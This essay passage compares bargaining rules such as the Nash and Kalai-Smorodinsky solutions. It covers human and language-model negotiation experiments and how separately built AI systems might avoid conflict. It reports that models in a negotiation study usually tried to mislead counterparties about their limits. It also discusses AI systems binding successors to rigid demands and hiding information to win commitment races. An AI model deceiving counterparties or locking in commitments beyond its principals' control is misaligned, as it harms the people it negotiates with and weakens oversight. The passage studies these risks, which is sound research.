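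Among the respondents, applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, 82 per cent gave Jones 8 grapefruits. Yaari and Bar-Hillel then gave other respondents a version about tastes, in which the same numbers were the amounts Jones and Smith would pay for the fruit instead of milligrams. Jones loves grapefruit and dislikes avocado, and Smith likes both moderately. Only 28 per cent of this group chose 8 grapefruits, and about a third gave Jones all 12.

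The two versions describe the same bargaining problem, so a rule that considers only utilities must give the same answer to both. Most people evidently didn't follow such a rule. They seem to have thought that a person who absorbs a vitamin badly deserves extra fruit, but that a person who enjoys fruit less does not. This matters for AI systems because it is unclear whether their goals are more like needs or more like tastes. People may give a system that requests computing time to run a hospital a different share from one that simply has a preference for computing time, even if the two systems have identical utility functions.

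### Can people learn to expect a particular rule?

In 1993 Ken Binmore and three co-authors tested whether a group could learn a focal point, using a bargaining game in which the familiar rules gave different answers. Each group first practised against computer opponents that steered it towards the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, equal gains or the largest sum. Its members then played each other for money.

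The groups began near the outcomes they had practised. Over later rounds, play moved towards outcomes that were stable when everyone pursued their own payoff, and different groups settled on different outcomes. Afterwards, people tended to describe their own group's outcome as fair. This fits Binmore's view that fairness norms select among stable outcomes and that a group's history determines which norm it has. It also suggests that asking people which rule is fair may partly measure which rule they are used to.

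Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) note in *Intuitions of Compromise* that Binmore's team had more difficulty pushing people towards the largest sum than towards the other three outcomes. Moore's team tested more directly whether people prefer the sum of utilities or the Nash product.

### The sum or the product?

The participants, all adults in the United States, judged compromises instead of bargaining over them. Each scenario described three proposals from a local health department, with different benefits for three groups of equal size. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while a second proposal cut it by $51 for all three. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

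When the two rules disagreed, 54 per cent of responses from people who saw only the numbers favoured the largest product and 17 per cent favoured the largest sum. The rest favoured the third proposal. Charts that helped people compare the options raised support for the product to between 67 and 76 per cent, depending on the chart. People favoured the product even when they saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the most area. The charts seem to have helped people understand the options a good deal. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42 per cent of responses without charts picked it, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

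This is good evidence against the plain sum as most people's idea of a compromise, but only weak evidence for the Nash solution over its two rivals. In the example above, the proposal with the largest product also gives everyone the same dollar saving, so Kalai's rule would choose it too. So would a rule that maximises the smallest fraction anyone gets of their best payoff. The main set of scenarios used only benefits of 1, 51 and 101. Any proposal that leaves a group with 1 has a product of at most 10,201, while any proposal that gives every group at least 51 has a product of at least 132,651. So in these scenarios, the proposal with the largest product never leaves the worst-off group with less than another proposal would.

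Moore and colleagues report that participants strongly preferred the Nash product to a rule that considers only the worst-off group. Participants also preferred it to a sum with a penalty for inequality, at every penalty size where the two rules disagreed. Earlier experiments by Justin Bruner and by Norman Frohlich's team found that people would rather raise the total than help only the worst-off. People's judgements therefore seem to lie between maximising the total and helping only the worst-off, as the product does. The study by Moore and colleagues didn't test the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

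Several language models answered the same scenarios. The best performer, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613), chose the proposal with the largest product more often than people did when the rules disagreed. But in the main scenarios where the rules agreed, it picked the recommended proposal more often than chance only if its prompt described how to calculate the product. It may therefore have used another method that happened to favor the same proposal as the product when the rules disagreed. Claude 3 gave similar results, and smaller models did worse. These models are several generations old, so their answers are weak evidence about current ones.

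The choice between sum and product can change an AI system's verdicts. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to the data behind Value Kaleidoscope, a system that lists the values for and against an action and combines them with a weighted sum. Using the product would have changed the verdict in about 15 per cent of 98,694 cases. In data from the Moral Machine, a large survey about self-driving cars, the two rules gave different verdicts in only 0.7 per cent of cases.

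### Why haggling over a price can't separate the rules

In most studies of language models as negotiators, the models haggle over a price. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $2.00 for a bag of rice and a seller would accept as little as $1.00. If both value money in proportion to its amount, all three rules again give the parties equal profits, which puts the price at the midpoint, $1.50.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) start from this example and compare models' prices with the Nash solution, which they note is the midpoint in their setting. A model that settles at $1.50 might be applying any of the three rules, but it might also be splitting the difference out of habit or facing an opponent that bargains exactly as hard as it does.

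Haggling can still test the predictions that all three rules share. If the parties know each other's limits, they should trade whenever both can gain, neither should accept a loss, and swapping their roles should swap their gains.

### How language models divide a surplus

In the rice study, two copies of the same model played the buyer and the seller of ten cheap household goods. In each round, both named a price and sent a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Five models each played 320 games. Depending on the game, one, both or neither of the parties knew the other's limit. Models reached a deal in at least 97.5 per cent of games under every condition. The table gives the buyer's share of the available surplus, counting failed deals as zero.

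| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 70.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4% | 69.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 66.1% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 59.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1% | 58.3% | 34.5% |

When both parties knew both limits, all five models settled near the midpoint. When only one party knew both limits, the uninformed party got more, contrary to economic theory. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed party opened with an ambitious price and the informed party moved towards it. The informed party usually tried to mislead the other about its own limit, but didn't get a better price by doing so.

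Training also moved prices away from the midpoint. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. When they trained only the buyer, the price fell by about 45 per cent of the surplus in the condition used for training. When the same trained model played both sides, it didn't learn to settle at the midpoint. Prices in most conditions moved in the seller's favour, and so many deals failed that the parties' combined gains dropped by up to 14 per cent of the surplus.

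In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five models (o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3-0324), pairing them in every combination, including with themselves. Neither side knew the other's limit, and the seller always named the first price. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 split the surplus almost evenly, with 48.5 per cent going to the buyer. When two copies of o3 bargained, the buyer got only 32.3 per cent, because o3 as a seller opened at about three times its cost and then conceded just enough to close the deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 11.6 per cent when buying from o3. The prompts recommended ambitious opening offers, so these figures partly reflect how well each model followed that advice.

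Models also differ in how well they avoid losses. Bergemann and colleagues included 200 items for which no price could benefit both sides. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5 per cent of these cases. The supply-chain study *When LLM Agents Negotiate* had models bargain with copies of themselves. At least one party accepted a loss in 19.2 per cent of the oldest models' negotiations, but in none of the flagships' (GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max). When flagships from different companies bargained with each other, 3 of 1,440 deals left a party with a loss, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. All three rules require at least that neither party takes a loss, and meeting this requirement appears to depend mainly on competence.

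Language models evidently don't all divide the surplus evenly. In the supply-chain study, nine models from three companies took part in 9,840 negotiations over a quantity and a payment. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's. Among the flagship models, the buyer's share ranged from 37.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 91.4 per cent for Qwen3-Max. We shouldn't expect exactly 50 per cent, because the buyer had private information about demand and the settings for each side's patience weren't balanced. But these conditions were the same for every model, so they can't explain why the models differed so much.

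Written messages also affected the split. When the researchers let copies of GPT-5-mini exchange only numbers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. None of the three rules would give a party more because of how it phrases its offers.

The one sign of a common pull towards equality came when the researchers told both agents how quickly each discounted future profits. The more patient side got more, as Rubinstein's theory predicts, but by a smaller margin. The buyer got 40.2 per cent when the seller was much more patient, compared with a prediction of about 13 per cent, and 70.9 per cent when the buyer was much more patient, compared with about 91 per cent. An equal-split norm learned from human text could produce this pattern, but so could imprecision, since errors tend to pull an extreme division back towards the middle.

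Models' behaviour against a fixed opponent also counts against a strong norm of equality. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), thirteen models haggled over a price with the same simulated opponent, whose limit they didn't know. Claude Opus 4.6 took 69.4 per cent of the available surplus, the most of any model, and Claude Opus 4.7 took 66.0 per cent. GPT-4o-mini took 18.9 per cent, mainly because it reached a deal in only about half of the games where one was possible. In the rice study, two copies of Opus 4.7 that didn't know each other's limits split the surplus almost evenly, with 51.7 per cent for the buyer and 45.8 per cent for the seller. The two settings differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the even split came from equal bargaining strength rather than a preference for sharing.

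### Trades that look even

People and language models may reach similar totals in different ways. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three for real money. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each person had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. The researchers then replayed the same games with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and groups of programs written to estimate the other players' values by Bayesian reasoning. Both models date from May 2024.

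With three colours of chip, people achieved 59 per cent of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent. The Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 per cent across versions of the game by asking for more chips than they offered and tolerating frequent refusals. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted.

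Trading one chip for one chip doesn't correspond to any of the three rules, even though it looks fair. Suppose one person values a blue chip at $0.20 and another values it at $0.90. If the first sells it to the second for a green chip worth $0.50 to both, the first gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40. Equal gains would require a price of 1.1 green chips. The players couldn't have calculated this because they didn't know each other's values. The only thing everyone could see was the number of chips, so trading equal numbers was an obvious focal point. AI systems that can't verify each other's goals might similarly find it easier to divide computing time or territory equally than to apply any rule based on utility.

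Qian and colleagues doubt that human norms of even exchange would last if people regularly dealt with other kinds of negotiator. People who learn that a model concedes easily may start to demand more from it, and people who keep meeting aggressive programs may stop offering even trades. Either way, people would no longer follow the focal point that models learned from older human text.

### A game that would separate the rules

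To find out which rule a model follows, we need a game in which the rules give different answers and both parties can see all the payoffs. The running example works if we change it so that A receives $20 times its share of the resource, B receives $10 times the square root of its share, and neither receives anything if they disagree. If both are told to maximise their expected dollars, we can treat dollars as their utilities.

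| | A's share | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai (equal dollars) | 0.390 | $7.81 | $7.81 |
| Even split of the resource | 0.5 | $10.00 | $7.07 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | $12.36 | $6.18 |
| Nash | 0.667 | $13.33 | $5.77 |
| Largest sum | 0.938 | $18.75 | $2.50 |

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky shares differ by less than five percentage points, so it would take many games to tell them apart. A cap like the one Nydegger and Owen used widens the difference, but the Nash solution is then the same as an even split of the money. A researcher would therefore want to use both games.

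Binmore's team had people play a game of this general kind, but none of the five language-model studies described here used one. In four of them, the parties could shift profits between themselves through a price or payment. The fifth, by Qian and colleagues, used a three-player game with private values and didn't compare the final divisions with any of the rules.

An experiment with language models would need its instructions designed as carefully as its payoffs. A model that recognises a textbook bargaining problem may calculate the Nash solution because textbooks do, then behave differently when the same payoffs appear in a contract dispute. The experiments with people give reason to vary whether the payoffs represent needs or tastes, and whether each side can see what the other stands to gain. The experiment should also pair models from different developers, since two copies of one model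 could agree on almost any rule without either having learned what other bargainers would expect.

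## Would separately built AI systems settle on the same rule?

Suppose different companies build A and B in the running example, and each system demands the share that its own rule gives it. If A uses the Nash solution and B uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, A demands 0.667 of the resource and B demands 0.382. These add up to 1.049, so in Nash's demand game both systems would get nothing. If they swapped rules, A would demand 0.618 and B 0.333, so they would reach a deal and leave about 5 per cent of the resource unused. Different rules are therefore most dangerous when each system has the rule that favours it.

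A mismatch does less harm when each party acts separately. Treutlein studies agents who each decide how much to do for the others' goals. He proves that if their trade-offs are smooth, the result is efficient only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. Suppose each of two agents can produce any payoffs x for the first and y for the second with x² + y² = 1. If each maximises only its own payoff, each gets 1 in total. If both weigh the two payoffs equally, each gets 1.414. If each counts its own payoff double, each gets 1.342, so they still get about 82 per cent of the possible gain. Two systems that must sign one contract or draw one border can't count on keeping part of the gain this way.

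### The case for the Nash solution

The agents in Treutlein's report live in parts of the universe so far apart that they can never interact. Each cooperates because its own choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will choose the same way. They have to arrive at the same compromise independently, so he looks for a focal point.

He thinks a rule can work only if it is simple and rests on plausible axioms, since otherwise two agents would be unlikely to both find it. The Nash solution is simple, because it only maximises the product of the agents' gains, and several sets of axioms and several bargaining games lead to it. Economists also discovered it first, and he expects many other civilisations would too. His Google Scholar searches found more than ten times as many papers on it as on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

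Treutlein admits that some of this may be an accident of history, since Nash is the more famous name and published first. He also calls the argument informal. It assumes that if one agent looks for plausible axioms and finds them, the others will find the same ones, which is a judgement about psychology and not a theorem. (He wrote most of the report in 2018 and published it in 2023.)

The historical accident that Nash's solution came first matters less for AI systems on Earth than for distant civilisations, where a famous mathematician might have discovered equal fractions first. Two systems that learned from the same human textbooks can each guess that the other has read about Nash. But each has also read about the alternatives, so B knows both that the Nash solution is the famous one and that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give it more.

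The many derivations are also less independent than they look. Nearly all the axiomatic ones assume scale invariance, so a system that thinks its gains can be compared with its opponent's has a single reason to reject almost all of those.

### Other focal points

One can make a similar case for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. "Everyone gets the same percentage of their best case" is at least as easy to state as "maximise the product", and it resembles how a bankrupt firm might pay every creditor the same percentage of what it owes them. People have also reached the solution from different starting points. Gauthier started from equal concessions, Nalebuff from treating gains and sacrifices alike, and Peyton Young from populations that make random mistakes. Its main weakness as a focal point is that it has several versions when there are more than two parties, so agents who all favoured equal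 fractions could still pick different versions.

Equal division of a visible resource may be a stronger rival than either. Both sides can check it without knowing each other's utility functions, but it can be wasteful when there are several resources. In the earlier example, where A mostly wants computing time and B mostly wants memory, splitting both resources in half gives each side a utility of 0.5, while trading gives each side 0.8. They could split everything equally and then trade, but they would generally need another rule to divide the gains from trading. A system that could seize three-quarters of a resource by force may also see no reason to accept half.

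At least three rules are candidates, and which one stands out probably depends on how the systems describe their dispute. They might settle on the Nash solution if they describe it in utilities, or on an even split if they describe it in hours of computing time.

Parties that share a rule can still fail to agree if they apply it to different problems. In the earlier war example, both sides might use the Nash solution, but A could measure gains from the threats it has chosen and claim 6, while B measures from the peaceful status quo and claims 5, when only 10 is available. Treutlein notes that small disagreements about the facts move the Nash solution only slightly, but in a single round of demands, there is no deal if the claims exceed the total by even a small amount. Systems in that position would do well to ask for a little less than their rule gives them.

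### Locked-in rules and the regress

Torges thinks it would be a mistake to leave this problem for the systems to solve. By the time they meet, training may already have given them fixed preferences about how to bargain. A developer could also lock in a rule deliberately, hoping to force everyone else to adapt, and others could race to do the same.

He compares this with human upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Joseph Henrich and colleagues found that average offers by Western university students usually ranged from 42 to 48 per cent, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Some evidence also suggests that people cooperate less with partners from other cultures, but Torges considers it weak because ordinary distrust of strangers could explain the lower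 cooperation.

His deeper argument is that systems with different rules can't simply agree on one, because every choice favours some systems over others. Choosing a rule is then another bargaining problem, and so is choosing a method for picking the rule, a regress he calls "incompatibility problems all the way down".

In the altered concert game from Stastny and colleagues, Bach is worth (4, 1) to the two friends and Stravinsky (2, 2). Maximizing the sum of payoffs selects Bach, equalizing gains selects Stravinsky, and the Nash solution selects a fair coin flip, worth (3, 1.5). The flip gives each friend three-quarters of their best payoff, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects it too.

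Now suppose each friend sends a program that applies one of these rules, and both programs can see the same coin.

| | Second uses largest sum | Second uses equal gains | Second uses Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| First uses largest sum | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 0.5 |
| First uses equal gains | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| First uses Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 3, 1.5 |

The friends want to use the same rule, but the first prefers the largest sum and the second prefers equal gains. This is the concert game again, with rules in place of concerts. Applying one of the rules to the table doesn't settle the choice, because each rule selects itself. The total is largest when both friends maximise the sum, the best equal payoffs come when both use equal gains, and the product is largest when both flip the coin. Van Damme's procedure has the same problem, because the parties would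 first have to agree to use it.

The regress shows that agreement isn't guaranteed, not that it's unlikely. People often settle disputes about procedure more easily than disputes about substance, partly because it's harder to see who a procedure will benefit. The friends might also settle on the coin flip because it is neither side's favourite.

Impartiality at least narrows the choice. Stastny and colleagues consider a game with possible agreements worth (15, 10) and (1, 11). No impartial measure of welfare would favour (1, 11), since swapping its payoffs gives (11, 1), which is worse for both players than (15, 10). But allowing lotteries weakens this conclusion. If disagreement is worth nothing to either player, the equal-gains rule would choose a lottery that gives (1, 11) a third of the time and (15, 10) otherwise, for an average of about 10.3 each.

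### An experiment with separately trained agents

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when agents train separately and then meet. Two of their four games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. They therefore do best if each takes only coins of its own colour.

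The other two games have several ways to cooperate. One is the altered concert game played repeatedly, and the other is a new version of Coin Game with two kinds of coin. The players must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the player of the same colour can take a disagreement coin. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. Letting the other player occasionally take a disagreement coin makes the payoffs more equal.

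The agents learned in one of two ways. An algorithm called LOLA makes each agent take into account how its behaviour will affect what the other learns, without giving it any explicit standard of fairness. In the other method, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent learns to maximise a measure of joint welfare and punishes an opponent that seems to be cheating. The measure was either the sum of payoffs or that sum minus a penalty for inequality.

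In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In the other two games, separately trained agents with the same welfare measure did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different measures did much worse. Separate LOLA runs of the concert game settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate. Nobody had given these agents a rule, so this is direct evidence that training can accidentally leave agents with incompatible conventions.

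The original agents sometimes punished an opponent that was only trying to make the result more equal. The researchers then built more flexible agents that accept a set of welfare measures. If one of these agents detects that its opponent is following a different measure, it picks again from its own set, and it punishes only behavior that still looks like cheating. The table gives scores in the new Coin Game, where 1 is the best possible result on at least one of the two measures and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate. Rows show which measures one agent accepts, and columns show which measures the other accepts.

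| | Sum only | Sum with inequality penalty only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Sum with inequality penalty only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two inflexible agents with different measures scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when they swapped places. As with A and B, this is probably because each agent uses the measure that favours it in the first arrangement and the measure that favours the other agent in the second. Making one agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

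These results come from small networks and simple games, and the agents knew each other's payoffs. The researchers didn't train any agents to follow the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky or Kalai solution. The experiment shows that mismatched standards can ruin cooperation, but not how often advanced systems would end up with them.

### The price of flexibility

Opponents can exploit a flexible agent. If it meets an agent that accepts only the inequality-averse measure, it ends up following that measure, which gives the other agent's developer a reason to make that agent stubborn. Torges considers the extreme case of a system that accepts any efficient offer. Such a system would rarely cause a war, but developers probably wouldn't want to deploy it.

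Stastny and colleagues also derive a limit on how well unexploitable agents can do. In the concert game, suppose the first friend's program aims for Bach and the second's aims for Stravinsky. If the first program let a stubborn opponent average more than 1, the second friend would do better by being stubborn than by accepting Bach. A program that never rewards stubbornness must therefore hold the second friend to 1, and by the same reasoning the second friend's program must hold the first friend to 2. The friends can then get at most (2, 1), which is much better than (0, 0), but both would prefer the coin flip.

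### Two agents planning a route

The language-model studies described earlier sometimes paired models from different developers, but they mostly involved haggling over prices, where the three rules produce the same result. A later paper, *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026), applies the rules to a more realistic task where they can produce different results.

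Shedlezki and Agmon study two agents that travel across a network to different destinations, each wanting to arrive as early as possible. Some points cause a delay, such as a gate that takes time to open, and the agents get through faster if they cooperate there. Each agent picks its whole route in advance. Shedlezki and Agmon look for pairs of routes that neither agent would want to change alone. They prove that at least one such pair always exists, and that if the agents cooperate in such a pair, they meet, travel together for one stretch, and then separate for good.

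When several stable plans exist, one may save more time for the first agent and another more for the second. The agents can choose between plans by lottery, and each bargaining solution needs a lottery over at most two plans. Suppose that meeting at gate 1 saves the first agent 8 minutes and the second 2, while meeting at gate 2 saves them 3 and 4. If they don't meet, they save nothing.

| | Chance of gate 1 | First agent's average saving | Second agent's average saving |
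|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 100% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Nash | 70% | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 56% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| Kalai (equal minutes) | 14% | 3.7 | 3.7 |

A shared random number can make similar rules almost compatible. Suppose both agents see the same random number between 0 and 100, and each goes to gate 1 if the number is below the percentage its rule gives. An agent using Nash and one using Kalai-Smorodinsky would then miss each other about 14 per cent of the time. An agent using Nash and one using equal gains would miss each other about 56 per cent of the time.

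Shedlezki and Agmon simulated the task on standard maps and compared the same four rules. In cases with more than one stable plan, all four gave nearly identical individual travel times, which were also close to those in the plan with the lowest total time. Having some way to coordinate mattered more than the choice of rule, because when over half of the points offered a chance to cooperate, the worst stable plans had much higher total times than the best plan. They conclude that agents can adopt a shared objective, such as the smallest total time, without losing much individually.

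This suggests that in some everyday tasks, almost any shared rule would do. But the reported times are averages, so the choice of rule could still matter a lot to one agent in some cases. The simulations also gave both agents the same rule, so they don't measure the effect of a mismatch. And a few minutes on a journey are easier to concede than a large share of territory.

### Could the systems reason their way to a shared rule?

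Torges considers the possibility that many advanced systems could avoid the regress because they might be reasonable enough to discuss which axioms are correct, or at least which ones both sides could accept, before committing to a rule. His only objection is that training may not produce such reasonableness. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents specifically to deliberate about axioms together.

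The reply has some force, because the systems would only need axioms they could both accept, not the correct ones. Economists haven't agreed on a single set in over seventy years, but unlike the systems, they don't risk war by failing to agree. But a capable system can usually work out which axiom favours it. B could give excellent philosophical reasons for individual monotonicity while knowing that the axiom gives it a larger share. If both systems did this, their debate about axioms would still be bargaining over shares.

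Deliberation would be more convincing if it took place before the systems knew which side of a dispute they would be on, or if each could check that the other's stated reasons were its real ones. It would also have to happen before they made any binding commitments.

### Could developers agree first?

Torges argues that developers are better placed to agree than the systems they build, because they know less about who would benefit. Suppose the developers of A and B each think their own system is equally likely to end up with either utility function. On the scales used in the running example, each expects a utility of 0.622 under the Nash solution, 0.618 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky or equal-gains rule, and 0.625 under the largest sum. These are almost the same, while failing to agree gives 0. Once a developer learns that its system has B's utility function, it expects 0.577, 0.618 and 0.5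 from the same rules, so the developers have more reason to disagree about which to use.

He adds that people dislike losses and tend not to care about vast stakes in proportion to their size, so human negotiators may care more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning a larger share of space. They may also not know what the best possible deals are. The political scientist Oran Young argued that negotiators who don't know this have more reason to explore possible deals and less reason to refuse to change position. They may miss some gains, but they are less likely to reach a stalemate.

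However, developers may not be equally ignorant. One that is well ahead of its rivals, or is backed by a powerful government, can guess that it would do well under a rule that reflects the parties' strength. Developers could also ask their AI systems to predict who would gain from each rule. The argument is therefore strongest for agreements made early, while those predictions are still poor.

Timing also affects the chance of agreement. If one developer is clearly ahead and picks a rule first, the others do best to follow, as someone would if a friend had already gone to the Bach concert. In a close race, developers might lock in different rules before seeing each other's choices. If they release a series of systems, each might keep its own rule and accept some bargaining failures now, hoping the others will switch later.

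Torges expects an agreement on compatible systems to need little enforcement, because a developer that broke it would cause failures that also hurt itself. This seems right if the other side's system is firm. If that system is flexible, a developer could gain by secretly making its own system more stubborn.

Systems could also become compatible without anyone planning it. Developers might adjust their products after early versions interacted badly, or they might all buy the same bargaining software. Similar training methods could help too, although the LOLA agents learned incompatible conventions despite being trained with the same method.

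The most thorough solution would be for developers to build one system together, leaving no separate systems to bargain. Torges thinks this would be better than building compatible systems, especially in a close race. But the developers would still have to bargain over how the joint system should trade off their goals, and running a merged project is expensive. He notes that organisations usually solve coordination problems by agreeing on standards instead of merging.

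### Training systems to follow one rule

Developers who agreed on a rule would still have to build it into their systems. Torges doubts they could do this directly with current methods, since a trained network may represent its way of bargaining only implicitly. Developers could instead agree on rewards and training environments, instructions for the people who rate a system's behaviour, or written guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. They could also agree on a procedure that combines both systems' descriptions of a dispute into one game and then applies a chosen rule. This would help with disagreements about the starting point as well as the rule.

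Training might not produce the intended rule. Stastny and colleagues trained tit-for-tat agents to maximise the sum in the repeated concert game, but some learned the equal outcome instead, and the researchers discarded those agents. A developer with one expensive system would need to detect such a failure before deployment. Torges suggests tournaments in which systems from different laboratories play each other. He also considers requiring new systems to pass tests against existing ones, but this would favour whoever deployed first and could encourage developers to race.

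It also matters who chooses the rule. One leading company, a group of developers, a standards body or a government could choose it, and anyone left out of the choice would have reason to object. Not knowing which side of a dispute their systems will be on helps developers agree, but it protects only those who might end up on either side. A developer knows that it won't be a country without advanced AI. If a few developers agreed on a fair way to divide the resources of space among their systems, everyone else might get nothing, even if the rule was impartial between the systems.

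People the systems do represent could also object if the rule gave them less because they are cautious or would do badly without a deal. If companies' agents share a rule for dividing profits, customers might worry that the companies are colluding. Torges lists the limits set by competition law as an open question.

Developers could reply that outsiders should prefer almost any shared rule to none, because a war between AI systems would hurt them too. That is a good reason to want some agreement, but it doesn't justify letting developers choose the rule alone. Outsiders would have the most influence before training starts, when the rule would still be easy to change.

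## What can AI systems do when they disagree about the fair division?

Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment. The demands then total 120 per cent, and neither successor can back down. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, uses this case in its 2026 research agenda.

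Each system could drop its demand if it finds that the other has made an incompatible one, but a system that visibly backs down gives the other a reason to demand more. Suppose that two systems split the resource evenly if both would back down, and that failure to agree is worth nothing to either. The table gives the first system's share.

| | The other is firm | The other backs down |
|---|---|---|
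| The first is firm | 0 | 0.6 |
| The first backs down | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A system does better by staying firm if the other system is more than 80 per cent likely to back down. If each system believes the other is that likely to back down, both stay firm and get nothing.

Waiting to see the other side's commitment has a similar problem. If B knows that A will react to what it sees, B gains by committing early. DiGiovanni suggests that A might therefore cut off its information about B until it can make its own commitment, so that B gains nothing by committing early. If B does the same, each side commits without knowing what the other has committed to.

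### Refusing some of the time

In the running example, suppose A makes one final demand for its Nash share of 0.667, while B thinks A's fair share is the Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 0.618. If B always accepts, A has no reason to ask for less. If B always refuses, both get nothing because of a dispute over 5 per cent of the resource.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a middle course, where B sometimes accepts an unfair demand, but just rarely enough that A would have done better by asking for what B considers fair. Here B would accept with a probability just under 0.618/0.667, or 0.927, so A would expect slightly less than 0.618.

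The gap is wider if B uses equal gains on a scale that doubles A's utility, because B's fair division then gives A only 0.390.

| Fair share for A, according to B | A's demand | B's chance of accepting (just under) | A's expected utility (just under) | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 0.667 | 0.927 | 0.618 | 0.535 |
| 0.618 | 0.8 | 0.773 | 0.618 | 0.345 |
| 0.390 | 0.667 | 0.585 | 0.390 | 0.338 |

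B also loses from this policy. Accepting A's demand of 0.667 would give B a utility of 0.577. When the gap is narrow, the talks fail about 7 per cent of the time, and B's refusals reduce its utility by 0.042 on average. When the gap is wide, the talks fail about 42 per cent of the time, and the average loss is 0.239.

B's probability of accepting a demand above 0.618 has to be just under 0.618 divided by that demand. If it were exactly that, A would expect 0.618 from any such demand. A could then ask for 0.8 without lowering its own expected payoff, although this would hurt B a good deal.

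With this rule, A gains nothing by adopting a self-serving idea of fairness, and two parties whose honest views differ slightly will usually still reach a deal without either having to convince the other. But the rule can influence A only if A knows about it before committing to a demand. If A has already bound itself to demand 0.667 because it expected B to give in, B's refusals can't change that demand, but B still has to refuse some of the time to keep its policy credible. B also needs to know A's utility function to calculate the right probability of refusing.

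When failure means war, refusals can be rarer, but each one does more harm. Suppose war is worth −10 to each party, A still demands 0.667, and B still thinks 0.618 is fair. A now has so much to lose that B can deter it by refusing about one time in 220. B's average payoff is 0.529, close to what it was before, but most of the loss from refusing now comes from the small chance of war.

In Yudkowsky's original 2013 version, which didn't use chance, a party could accept a deal it thought unfair, provided the other side did worse than it would have done under the fair one. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises this by giving each party a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. In Stuart Armstrong's variant, each party receives what the other thinks it deserves. A would get 0.618 of the resource and B would get 0.333, leaving about 5 per cent unused. B's utility is then 0.577, more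 than the 0.535 it expects from refusing at random. With the wider gap, 28 per cent of the resource goes unused, but B's utility is still 0.577 instead of 0.338.

In this variant, A's payoff depends only on B's view of fairness, so A could claim that B deserves almost nothing without lowering its own payoff. So B would still want to reduce A's payoff slightly for greedier claims.

### Keeping the demands but making conflict cheaper

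Another approach keeps the demands the same and changes what happens when they conflict. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider players who each send a representative to play a game for them. The players don't know how the representatives will play, but they can change the representatives' instructions. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to these instructions that leaves no player worse off and may leave some better off, however the representatives would have played under the original instructions.

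For example, suppose that if A and B fail to agree, they fight a war that each is equally likely to win and that destroys half of the computing time. War is then worth 0.25 to A and 0.354 to B. With war as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives A 0.601 of the computing time and equal gains gives it 0.560. If A uses the Nash solution and B uses equal gains, their demands add up to 1.041, which is more than the whole, so they fight.

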